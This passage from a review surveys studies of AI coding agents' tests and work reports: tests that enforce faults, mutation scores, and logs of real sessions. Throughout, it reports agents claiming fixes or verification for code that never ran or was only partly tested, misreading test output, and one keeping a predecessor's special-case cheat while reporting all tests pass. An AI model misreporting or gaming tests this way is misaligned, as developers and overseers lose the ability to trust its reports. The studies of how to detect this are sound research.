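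When Zhao and colleagues added more demanding tests that combined features and were visible to the agent, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that can do the work and lacks only the signal that tests provide.

The gap doesn't always appear. In the main part of a trial by Sion and April, a strong agent wrote 15 programs from precise specifications for three small services, and all of them passed every hidden test. An earlier pilot showed a gap only because the hidden tests for one task required behavior that the specification had left open. Faulty hidden tests can therefore produce a positive gap, and a gap of zero doesn't prove that a program is correct.

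### What the builder did not think of

An agent can understand a specification well and still write a weak test suite for it. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents the specifications of 165 command-line applications, without the code, and asked for a complete test suite for each. The benchmark has an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking one requirement. Its reference tests kill every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible.

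Claude Opus 5 did best, but its suites killed only 55.5% of the mutants, even though 96.1% of its tests passed on the correct application. GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%, and the other four agents each killed fewer than 40%. When the researchers asked Opus 5 to build the applications from the same specifications, its programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests, so poor understanding of the specifications can't explain most of the mutants its tests missed. Access to the working program didn't help much. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of valid tests from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

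Many of the missed mutants could be caught only with an input that the tests didn't include. For example, the specification of ast-grep, a code-search tool, lets a user search several files at once. One mutant ignored the second file. Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault, while Opus 5 used two and caught it. Other mutants survived because the tests checked the output too loosely. One mutant produced a setup script for the wrong command shell, and Opus 5 missed it because its test checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

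Opus 5's suite alone killed 54% of the mutants, and pooling the suites of three models raised that to 59%. The remaining 41% survived all three suites, which suggests that different models overlook many of the same things.

These scores don't mean that the best agent's tests would miss 45% of real bugs. Egashira and colleagues designed the mutants to be hard to find. An application typically has hundreds of reference tests, and 73% of the mutants fail only one of them. But the specifications were unusually helpful. On 30 applications, replacing them with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%.

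If an agent's tests mainly cover cases it has already considered, they should do little to improve its own work. Consistent with this, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* reports that writing tests only slightly helped agents resolve issues in existing projects, and that GPT-5.2, which wrote almost no new tests, performed about as well as top-ranking agents. Agents may check their work in other ways, such as by printing values while the program runs.

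### Agent and human tests in open-source projects

Developers' own tests have gaps too. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, the existing suites killed 59% of the testable mutants in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and only 16% in pandas. Any claim that agents write worse tests therefore needs a comparison with tests written by people.

In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's. They used a program to search the text of Python tests for strong assertions, inputs at the edge of the normal range, and signs that a test might pass on one run and fail on the next. They counted an assertion as strong if it checked something specific, such as an exact value, and as weak if it checked only that a value existed.

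In the comparison with a random sample of agent files, 85% of the agents' assertions and 88% of the people's were strong. Agents tested zero as an input in 27.7% of cases, against 11.2% for people, and also tried missing values and empty collections more often. The agents' files contained more warning signs of instability, such as random values and access to files on disk, averaging 0.41 per file against 0.30. The published results count these signs in the text of the files and don't include repeated runs, so they don't show how many tests were unstable.

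The figures on assertions are weak evidence because the program couldn't interpret the plain `assert` statements that pytest users normally write, including those in every refund test shown so far. It recognized assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agent files. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison of assertion strength.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes that agents had made to test files and found that 80.2% added only weak assertions or none. This figure seems to contradict the previous study's because the two studies count different things. Here, a change that corrects a file name or adds test data would count as weak if it added no assertion, even if the file already had some. Among newly created files, which avoid that problem, the share with strong assertions ranged from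 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so they describe older agents.

A broader comparison found fewer differences. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) studied 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects and compared those with and without visible agent involvement inside the same project. Comparing within projects matters because projects that use agents may already have different testing habits. Pull requests with agent involvement added tests more often, and those tests more often had an oracle. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build, they detected no difference in how much of the changed production code the tests covered.

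Among pull requests that changed only tests, those with agent involvement covered about 11 percentage points less of the code they exercised, but that result comes from only 11 projects. Milanese and colleagues consider the effect on test quality uncertain. None of these three studies put faults into the code to see which group's tests would catch them.

### Checking the test itself

A team can find out something about a new test before it relies on it. One check is to run the test on the code from before the fix, where it should fail for the expected reason. Suppose the shop's function still pays every refund, and the agent writes this test:

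```python
def test_large_refund_is_held():
    assert refund(600, False) == "held"
```

The test fails on the old code because the function returns "paid". It passes once the agent adds the approval rule. An `is not None` assertion would have passed on the old code too, which would have shown the team that it can't detect the missing rule.

The reason a test fails matters because a broken test also fails. If the test file misspells the name of the module it imports, the run stops before the assertion. The agent may then correct the spelling and the function together and see the test pass, although nobody has seen the assertion fail. Similarly, when a new feature's function doesn't exist yet, every test of it fails, including useless ones. A developer can avoid this by first writing a placeholder that returns a wrong answer.

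Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a workflow at the software company Salesforce that turns each success criterion into tests, confirms that they fail for the expected reason, and only then lets an agent write the code. The workflow also links every criterion to a test, because a failing test can't reveal a requirement that has no test. The evidence is the company's own experience with one feature and a second work item, without a comparison group.

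Checking that a test fails on the old code can't detect a misreading that the test shares with the new code. If the agent misreads the limit as 5,000 dollars, it may write a test that expects a 6,000-dollar refund to be held. That test fails on the old code with a convincing message and passes on the new code, which still pays a 600-dollar refund that should need approval. Charoosaei and colleagues ran their fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request and found that, among those they could compare, only 0.2% asserted behavior that had already existed. Requiring tests to fail first would therefore have screened out very few of them, unless someone also questioned why they failed.

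A gate should not require every new test to fail before the code change. For example, a test that checks that a 100-dollar refund still goes through should pass both before and after the change.

The other check is mutation testing. A gate can require, for example, that the suite kill 90% of the mutants in the changed code. Sion and April would adjust this threshold to the risk, so that the tests for an access rule must kill every mutant of its checks, while a formatting tool might need only ordinary examples. A single percentage for a whole change can hide the important cases. If four of 40 mutants survive, the score is 90%, even if all four are in the approval rule.

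Someone has to decide which mutants to leave out of the score because they don't change the program's behavior. An agent with permission to do so could raise its score without improving a test. Mutation testing can also be slow. Running a two-minute suite on 500 mutants takes almost 17 hours on one machine, so teams would normally mutate only the changed functions and run only the tests that reach them.

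Tests with a high mutation score can still miss faults that involve several parts of a program. In the trial by Sion and April, the builder's tests killed a median of 95.2% of the mutants but detected only 85.1% of the faults the researchers had planted in the services. One service used a key to recognize repeated payment requests, and that key had to be tied to the user, not to a single login session. The agent wrote this correctly but never tested it, so its tests accepted a version that tied the key to the session.

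Mutation also can't alter missing code. The supervised C compiler accepted invalid programs because it lacked the checks to reject them. To find an omission like that, someone has to compare the tests with the specification.

### Benchmark tasks and production work

Most of these experiments start with faulty code, so they can't establish how often an agent's tests let a fault through in ordinary work. That also depends on how often the code is wrong, which the experiments don't estimate. Suppose 5% of a company's pull requests contain a fault that the existing tests miss, and a tool generates 1,000 tests spread evenly across all the pull requests. About 50 would test faulty code, and if 17% of those enforced the fault, as the experiments suggest, the company would have eight or nine harmful tests. At a fault rate of 20%, it would have 34.

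Seeded faults are also simpler than many real ones. A mutant typically changes one operator or value, whereas a production failure may occur only when two services, an unusual customer record and a delayed message combine. Konstantinou and colleagues used faults that models had made, but in short functions. Zhao and colleagues used much larger programs, which agents built from scratch to a written specification. A developer at the refund shop is more likely to give the agent two sentences of instructions and a large existing codebase.

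The experiments also largely leave out people. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated a developer who accepts every generated test without checking it. An experienced reviewer who knows the shop's rule might notice the 5,000 in an assertion immediately, or might approve 400 lines of tidy tests without reading them. To measure the risk in production, researchers would have to follow real releases, record who wrote and reviewed the tests, and trace the faults that reached customers back to the tests that should have caught them.

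## Experiments on how agents read and report their own checks

Even when the tests are sound, an agent may misreport their results. In several studies from late 2026, researchers measured this discrepancy by comparing each agent's final report with saved records of its commands, the test runner's output and the file versions.

An agent's report on the refund shop could go wrong in three ways:

| What happened | What the agent reports | Failure |
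|---|---|---|
| The database never started, so the refund test stopped before its assertion | "The refund test passes" | No run |
| The runner executed 240 tests and 3 failed | "All 240 tests pass" | Misread run |
| The refund test passed | "Large refunds now need approval everywhere in the shop" | Stretched run |

A run on an earlier version of the code also counts as no run, because nothing tested the code that the agent delivered.

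A gate that reads the runner's results for the current revision guards against missing and misread runs, but not against stretched ones, because in those the test did pass.

### Correct verdicts in inaccurate reports

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, Alibaba Cloud, 2026) tested whether language models can accurately read the record of a check. Two models assessed 16 checks from software-repair tasks, with or without the execution record and with or without the bug description. Running every check in all four combinations produced 128 outputs. Each output had to give a verdict on the check, state the facts of the run, and claim no more than the evidence allowed.

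| Output | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict, correct facts, claim within the evidence | 95 |
| Correct verdict, facts misreported | 16 |
| Correct verdict and facts, claim too broad | 11 |
| No verdict delivered | 6 |

All 122 delivered verdicts were correct, but the text accompanying 27 of them (22%) contained a false fact or an excessive claim. A program that read only the verdicts would have missed these errors. The 128 outputs come from only 16 checks, so they are not 128 independent trials.

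A model can also state the facts correctly without reaching the right verdict. In one condition of Gao's experiment, which used 25 checks from 13 tasks, the model Qwen3 stated the facts correctly in 40 of 50 outputs but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight of those 40, it did not draw the conclusion the facts supported. So a model's accuracy on verdicts is a poor guide to its accuracy on facts, and vice versa.

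The clearest cases of a model misreading its own runs come from a smaller trial. The model chose one of three candidate repairs, saw that repair's results on three checks, and then predicted the results for all nine combinations of repair and check. In 4 of 16 final answers, it contradicted a result it had already received. All four answers concerned the same task in the Rust library SmallVec, so the trial shows that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often. When Gao had a program point out such conflicts, there were fewer contradictions, but the answers overall were no better than after an ordinary second review.

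### Edits that stop the tests from starting

Gao also had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, repair known bugs in open-source projects. They made 118 attempts on 31 tasks, with two named checks for each task.

One task concerned Django, a Python framework for building websites. Devstral edited `call_command`, the function that runs Django's administrative commands, and used a name there that it had not imported. The test runner calls the same function at startup, so the missing import caused an error that crashed it before it reached either test. Both suites returned unknown, but Devstral reported that it had fixed the bug.

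To find out what the tests would have shown, Gao restored the original function while the runner started, then switched to Devstral's version before the tests began. Both tests ran and failed. In three attempts at the same task, Qwen's edits had also kept the runner from starting. Those edits failed too once the tests could start, but Qwen had ended the attempts without claiming a fix.

This technique is useful for diagnosis but can't certify a repair. Gao built an artificial fault that struck only during startup. The test passed with the original function in place during startup, but the real program would still have failed to start.

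In a second case, pytest was both the program under repair and the test runner. The bug concerned the mode of a file object. Qwen's edit also deleted the return value of a neighboring function that pytest calls when it starts, and all four final checks came back unknown. When Gao restored only the return value, the tests could run again. Three control checks passed, and the check for the bug failed because the bug was still there. Qwen did not claim success in this case either.

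The agent claimed a fix in one of the five blocked endings, which involved only two bugs. That is too few to estimate a rate. Both projects are also unusual because the code under repair helps run the tests, although something similar could happen in the refund shop if an agent broke the module that loads the settings for every test. As Gao notes, ordinary error messages already revealed these failures. A gate that blocks on unknown results would have stopped the change regardless of what Devstral wrote.

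The false result may come from the tool that the agent calls. Gao examined a helper script from Superpowers, a collection of procedures for coding agents. If npm, which the script uses to start JavaScript tests, was missing, the script could finish by printing a message that all tests were clean when none had run. An agent that repeated this message would pass on a false result without misreading anything. Gao removed npm on purpose, and the script doesn't behave this way where npm is properly installed.

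Sometimes an agent runs a script that never runs the code it is meant to test. Gao screened 2,283 published repair attempts for agents that had tested their own stand-in for the project's code, and studied five cases closely. In all five, the agent's script passed on the faulty original, the official fix and the agent's patch, so it could not have detected the bug. Tests of the real behavior passed only with the official fix. Two agents submitted their patches after their scripts passed, and the other three ran out of budget. One script imported the real Django but supplied the data ready-made, so the database-ordering code that contained the bug never ran.

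### Code that never ran in its final form

Longer jobs give an agent more chances to change something after its last test. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten tasks the coding agent started from scratch, and in five it tried to raise an existing agent's score. It could test its work on visible cases, and the researchers then ran the finished agent on hidden ones. Five models did each task once.

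The researchers compared each agent's final report with the commands it had run, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received:

| | Built from nothing | Improved an existing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 |
| Runs with a final report | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Completion claims that the records contradicted | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
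| Admissions that the records contradicted | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted 9 of the 40 completion claims (22.5%). That is 15% of all 61 reports, but the agent made no completion claim in 21 of them.

In four of the six contradicted reports on new agents, the builder said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but some or all of the code in question never ran in its final form. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the main program of its bug-repair agent produced the required output for both visible cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. Comparing file digests would have exposed the change.

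The other contradictions look more like misread runs. Qwen3.6 received scores of 5 out of 100 for its web-research agent and a note that no citations matched. One round later, it described the agent as validated, with every citation leading to a source. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own notes listed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks that had got worse. In one run by GPT-5.5, the final report described improvements from round four, but the delivered version was from round three and didn't contain them.

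Wang and colleagues counted conservatively and did not treat an agent's report as unsupported just because its product failed on the hidden cases. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A builder that accurately reported its visible score is not among the nine, even if its product was nearly useless.

The records did not contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted a shortfall, so a reviewer with little time could reasonably start with the confident reports, though 21 is a small number. AI agents proposed the labels for this analysis, and the researchers reviewed them.

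In ten further tasks, the coding agents added features to existing agent products. Of the 33 products they delivered, 13 themselves made false claims when run. One, based on the coding agent OpenHands, reported that it had applied a change to the user's files exactly once, but the log showed that it had never applied the change. A team that uses a coding agent to build another agent may need to check the reports of both.

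### A test that passed for the wrong reason

In Gao's most instructive case, the requested operation did nothing even though the tests ran on the final code, they passed, and the agent read the result correctly.

Programs often collect text in a buffer and send it to the screen later. Flushing the buffer sends the text immediately, which is useful for a progress message such as "Working...". Django's administrative commands write their output through an object called `OutputWrapper`, which passes text on to the real output. Because of a bug, the wrapper didn't pass on calls to `flush()`, so they had no effect.

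The obvious repair is to make `flush()` pass the call on, and Devstral did that. Qwen instead made every write flush the output, and left `flush()` as it was. In simplified form:

```python
class OutputWrapper:
    def write(self, text):
        self._out.write(text)
        self._out.flush()      # Qwen added this line

    def flush(self):
        pass                   # still does nothing
```

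Django's official test replaces the underlying flush function with a mock, a stand-in that records whether anything has called it. The test then does roughly this:

```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert flush_mock.called
```

For each line, the table gives whether the underlying output is flushed:

| Line of the test | Devstral's repair | Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|
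| `out.write("Working...")` | no | yes |
| `out.flush()` | yes | no |
| `out.write("OK")` | no | yes |
| Flushed at least once? | yes, so the test passes | yes, so the test passes |

The assertion checks only whether a flush has happened at some point. With Qwen's patch, a flush happens twice, both times because of a write. Gao traced the calls and found that none came from the line the test was meant to check.

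A stricter test clears the mock's memory just before the call that matters:

```python
out.write("Working...")
flush_mock.reset_mock()
out.flush()
assert flush_mock.called
```

Devstral's repair passes this version and Qwen's patch fails it. On an ordinary screen a user might never notice the difference, since each piece of text now appears immediately. Gao also tried an output object that can write but has no flush function. Django had accepted such objects before Qwen's patch, which introduced a new fault by crashing on them.

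The trace also showed two flushes on the correct repair, where Gao had predicted one. The second seems to come from Python's cleanup, which closes the wrapper, and so flushes it, once the program no longer uses it. The official test therefore passes on the correct repair even without its `out.flush()` line.

Qwen produced the same patch in two attempts and claimed a fix both times. Both claims met a demanding standard, since the two named checks had passed on the exact code Qwen delivered. The patch also passed every additional official check Gao had selected. But the run showed only that something had flushed the output, and Qwen went further by claiming that `flush()` worked. Most human reviewers who saw the same passing result would probably have accepted that claim.

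### Two checks pass, and the wider suite fails

Other overstated claims in Gao's study were easier to catch. One task concerned a pytest function that returns recorded warnings. When asked for a general type of warning, the function should also find more specific types within it. Both models made it accept only exact matches, then passed the two named checks and reported a fix. The change failed pytest's broader existing tests. In a Django task about the order of database results, Qwen's patch passed all six of its final checks but broke an ordering rule that existing tests covered.

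In these cases, "Both requested checks pass" would have been an accurate report. Running the full suite would have shown that "fixed" was inaccurate. Gao doesn't claim that the detailed tracing finds more defects than an ordinary full test run, and presents it mainly as a way to explain why a result occurred.

An agent's explanation of its repair can also be wrong even when the repair is right. In a task on a C++ library for the JSON data format, the models' notes attributed the bug to a returned iterator, an object that marks a position in a list. Gao tested the iterator separately and found it correct in all 32 cases, while the list itself was wrong in 12. Models that received the notes still repaired the bug. A reviewer who sees the tests pass could easily take the false explanation as confirmed.

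Gao tested small open models on tasks chosen because they were likely to show such effects, and often designed the analyses after seeing the results. Gao also used OpenAI's Codex to draft text and prepare code for the experiments and analysis. This matters little for the individual cases, since anyone can follow the flush test line by line, but the study gives no basis for estimating how common such cases are.

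### True test results and an unfinished task

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found exaggerated claims in current commercial agents. Four of them (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) extended small web services, each in three steps. Some worked with a one-page file of coding rules, some with a neutral file of similar length and some with neither. After every step, Dhuri ran hidden tests and read the agent's final message.

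Dhuri counted a claim of completion as an over-claim when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The agents claimed completion 209 times in 504 steps, and 11 of those claims, about 5%, were over-claims. All 11 came from the 36 steps that Codex CLI took under the rules file. They involved only four services, because each step builds on the code from the previous one. In a separate set of tasks about a suspicious software package, Dhuri confirmed two more over-claims, one by Codex CLI and one by OpenCode, for a total of 13.

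The cause was a conflict between two rules. One told agents to require an idempotency key, a value that lets a service recognize a repeated request, wherever a request might be retried. The other told them to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI required the key in parts of the service where the task hadn't mentioned it. Its own tests passed, but the hidden tests didn't send the key, so the service rejected their requests. In one step, Codex CLI reported that all 17 of its tests had passed, while the service passed 1 of 3 hidden tests. Codex CLI's final hidden-test score averaged 99% without the file, 100% with the neutral file and 68% with the rules. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

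Codex CLI's statements about its own tests were true, so it would be unfair to call these reports dishonest. The file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, and Dhuri considers Codex CLI's interpretation defensible. The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own reading of the tasks. The pattern resembles the shared misreadings of code and tests that Konstantinou and colleagues studied, but Codex CLI stated its extra requirement in its first message on each of the four services, where a reviewer could have caught it.

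Dhuri found no sign that agents skipped the tests. In all 288 steps by Claude Code and Codex CLI, whose commands Dhuri could read, the agent ran the tests before writing its final message. The tasks were much shorter than those in AgentSWE, where a builder could work for hours, which may explain part of the difference. Dhuri alone classified the messages, and ran each combination of agent, service and file only once.

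### Taking over someone else's passing tests

An agent may also report on tests that pass because of what somebody else did. Some tools switch models mid-task, so the second model inherits the first one's files and conversation. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, gave models sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated. The new model was supposed to check the work, repair it, tell its team and make no false claims.

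Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic failed 56 of 165 such runs on coding tasks. In 44 of the 56, the cheat was still in the final code. In one task, an earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for a single input so that a faulty test would pass. Claude Opus 5.5 took over and described the test as a typo, but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the faulty test failing.

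Claude's statement was literally true, and an execution record would have confirmed it. A gate that requires every test to pass would have accepted Claude's version and blocked Astra's, although only Astra's code was correct. An agent in that position has to leave the test failing and explain why, unless it has permission to correct the test.

Many of the models saw the cheat, objected to it and kept it. Wu and colleagues tried showing the new model a list of what had changed before it took over. When the earlier model had edited a test file, the edit survived in 1 of 18 runs with the list, compared with 17 without it. The list helped less when the cheat was a special case in the code, which survived in 16 of 24 runs instead of 22. These follow-up samples are small.

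### A reminder that moved the false claims to later

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested an intervention that might be expected to reduce unsupported claims, though that was not its main purpose. They gave the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B 102 bug-repair tasks and blocked each task in five different ways, such as making the source files read-only, for 510 runs with the intervention and 510 without it. In both groups, the model could either declare the task complete and state in a field whether it had verified the result, or call a tool to ask a person for help.

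The intervention used fixed rules and no second model. A program scanned the output for signs of a lasting obstacle. If a write to a file had failed, a listing showed that the administrator owned the file, and the system refused to change the permissions, the program added a reminder to the conversation for the agent to consider what it could still diagnose, repair or usefully change before deciding how to finish. It also provided a template for a help request, with the error messages and attempted commands already filled in. The agent still made the decision, and the program did not check the agent's claims of verification.

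When the agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle and the agent continued. The researchers counted a claim of verification as unsupported if no relevant check had run on the delivered code after the last edit.

| Runs with an unsupported claim | Without the reminder | With the reminder | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first ending or help request | 13 of 510 | 5 of 510 | 0.035 |
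| Whole run, including work after help | 22 of 510 | 32 of 510 | 0.156 |

The first-phase reduction in unsupported claims did not last. Over whole runs, agents with the reminder made more unsupported claims, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. Neither p-value is adjusted for the number of comparisons in the study, so the 0.035 is weaker evidence than it looks.

The reminder raised the number of help requests from 83 to 217, which may explain the result. An agent that stops to ask for help doesn't declare its work verified, so fewer runs got as far as making a claim. After the script removed the obstacle, many more agents got a second chance to make one. By subtraction, 9 of the 83 resumed runs without the reminder (11%) and 27 of the 217 with it (12%) ended in an unsupported claim. On these figures, the reminder changed when the model made its claims but had no visible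 effect on their accuracy. It did serve its main purpose, raising the share of blocked tasks that the model eventually solved from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Unsupported claims were more common when nothing blocked the agent. On 149 ordinary tasks where no reminder appeared, Chen and colleagues confirmed 14 unsupported claims in one group and 13 in the other, about 9% in each. An unblocked agent has to notice for itself that it edited the code after its last test, whereas a blocked agent has an obvious reason to mark its work as unverified. A single AI assistant, Codex, reviewed the claims with access to the overall results.

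In a far larger collection of runs from eight models, the same researchers found 5,674 in which the agent declared its result verified. Their audit supported 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved, so the share of false claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%. Such a review takes a lot of work because, to settle a single claim, a reviewer has to find the agent's last edit and then look for a later run that tested the delivered files and had some bearing on the task.

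## What recorded work sessions show

Researchers chose the tasks in the experiments described so far. Logs of real sessions show developers who wanted working software and often objected when they didn't get it. These logs can indicate how often reports are wrong in ordinary use, but nobody can rerun the work, so researchers have to judge each claim from what is in the log.

### The SWE-chat collection

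Much of this evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of sessions from developers who use a logging tool made by Entire.io. Once a developer switches it on, the tool records the prompts, the agent's answers, its commands and their output. It stores the log on a separate branch of the project's repository and links it to the commits that followed. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public repositories with such logs, keep those whose licenses allow redistribution, and remove personal details and passwords.

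The September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and about 16% came from Entire.io's own repository.

The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and the collection contains no private company code. It also lacks some of the worst sessions, because when a developer throws away everything the agent produced, no commit follows and the log never reaches the repository. A false report that wasted someone's afternoon may be missing for this reason.

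Between the collection's April and September releases, the share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44% to 59%. Much of the evidence below comes from sessions recorded by April, so it may not describe current agents well.

### What developers objected to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. They looked for breakdowns revealed by developers' objections. A language model proposed candidates, and a second pass discarded those the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

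In 22.6% of the breakdowns, the agent had misreported its own work, which Tang and colleagues call inaccurate self-reporting. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was completely finished and that the feature worked. The agent answered that all 10 items were complete. The developer replied with an error message. The database lacked a column that the feature needed.

The 22.6% is a share of the objections, so it doesn't measure the share of reports that were wrong. It excludes false reports that nobody noticed, as well as accurate reports.

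Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per developer message fell, while the share of breakdowns that involved misreporting grew. Misreporting could still have become less frequent per message. For example, if breakdowns fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages and the share involving misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, misreporting would fall from 2 to 1.5 cases per 100 messages.

A change in tools may also explain part of the growth in misreporting as a share of breakdowns. Later months contain more sessions with command-line agents, where misreporting made up 26.7% of breakdowns, compared with 20.4% for agents built into code editors. The share still rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

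### Eleven types of unsupported claim

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft studied what the agents had misreported. They call an unsupported claim "unfaithful". They started with 1,221 of the misreporting cases that Tang and colleagues had labeled, and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims, which they compared with the logs. The logs were inconclusive for 56 claims, and the researchers sorted the other 339 into eleven types.

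| Group | Type | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | Work called complete with a required part missing | 110 | 32.4% |
| | Promised behavior fails under some condition | 71 | 20.9% |
| | A real step or check treated as proof of something further | 56 | 16.5% |
| Misreported observations | Wrong outcome of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
| | Wrong account of what the agent did | 13 | 3.8% |
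| | Wrong number | 11 | 3.2% |
| Misattributed evidence | Work or results credited to the wrong object | 13 | 3.8% |
| | Work or results credited to the wrong version | 12 | 3.5% |
| | Information credited to the wrong source | 3 | 0.9% |
| Faulty explanations | Unproven cause | 25 | 7.4% |
| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 | 5.0% |

Some claims belong to more than one type. Overstated success accounts for 235 of the 339 claims, or 69.3%.

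In one session, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the web page requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in the real program.

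An agent can also misreport a check that did run. One agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for formatting and style problems, and filtered the output down to one line, which showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean," but Biome can print that line even when it has found problems. A later check found a formatting error.

### 225 passing tests and a healthy server

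Two of the cases involve checks that passed, but in neither did the passing check establish what the agent reported.

In the first session, a user wanted an agent to resolve conflicts in an open pull request from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request still showed conflicts. When the user pointed this out, the agent tried another branch name, which didn't help. It eventually found the mistake, pushed the commit to the fork and confirmed that the pull request now contained it.

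The test results were accurate, and even a complete execution record would have shown 225 passes. Catching the error required comparing the commit the agent tested with the latest commit in the pull request. GitHub's page already showed that the conflicts remained.

In the second case, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started. A health check shows only that whatever is running responds properly, so the agent also needed to confirm which revision was running.

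### What it took to sort a problem out

After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took a mean of 4.3 further user turns (median 3), and nine or more in the slowest tenth of cases. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6). This includes waiting for commands to finish but not the time users spent reading and typing, so it doesn't measure human effort.

Some of that effort would have been needed even if the agent had reported accurately. In the pull request case, someone still had to get the commit to the fork. The follow-up figures include the effort of both correcting the report and finishing the work.

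Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues note that broken software can annoy people regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

### Reports that nobody had challenged

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and, where possible, selected one report from each. They removed reports that were unsuitable or unclear in scope, which left 435. One researcher labeled every report by comparing it with the session log up to that point, and a second reviewed the labels.

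The study found at least one unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

A claim counted only if the log contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the log established. A missing test alone wasn't enough. Reports whose only doubtful claims couldn't be resolved were treated as having no claims that met this standard, so the true share may be higher. However, the second researcher reviewed existing labels, which is a weaker safeguard against an overly strict reading than labeling the reports independently.

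The team also built FaithDetector, which has the model GPT-6 Astra look for the kinds of error in the table above. The detector receives a report and the log that preceded it, but none of the later conversation. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
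| False alarms, among 1,872 supported claims | 42 | 78 |
| Recall (share of unsupported claims found) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

The counts follow from the published percentages and the total of 2,356 claims in 409 reports. FaithDetector raised about one false alarm for every ten reports, which a reviewer could probably tolerate. It missed 63 unsupported claims, so a report without an alarm may contain some.

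In one false alarm, an agent reported that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The file hadn't existed before, the command succeeded, and `npm install` normally creates it. Stricter labelers might count this flag as correct, so the detector's precision depends on how much inference labelers accept.

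Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share errors. They tested the detector only on sessions from public repositories. It reads the same log the researchers read, so it can't recover anything missing from the log.

### Overselling in 8,600 sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organization Transluce, covers 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. Transluce also posted the study on the forum LessWrong in 2026.

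In the paper's terms, an agent "oversells" when a reasonable user who read only its messages would think the work was materially better, more complete or better verified than the evidence in the log supports. This includes claiming certainty about something it never checked, leaving out errors it saw, and reporting work it never did. The label applies only if the agent could easily have made an accurate statement, such as "I did not run the tests". A caveat excuses the agent only if it names the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit issues" is not enough when the test suite was never run. The original claim still counts as overselling even if the agent later corrects it.

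Claude Opus 5 applied this rubric to the sessions. A case was severe if the conduct was flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching production.

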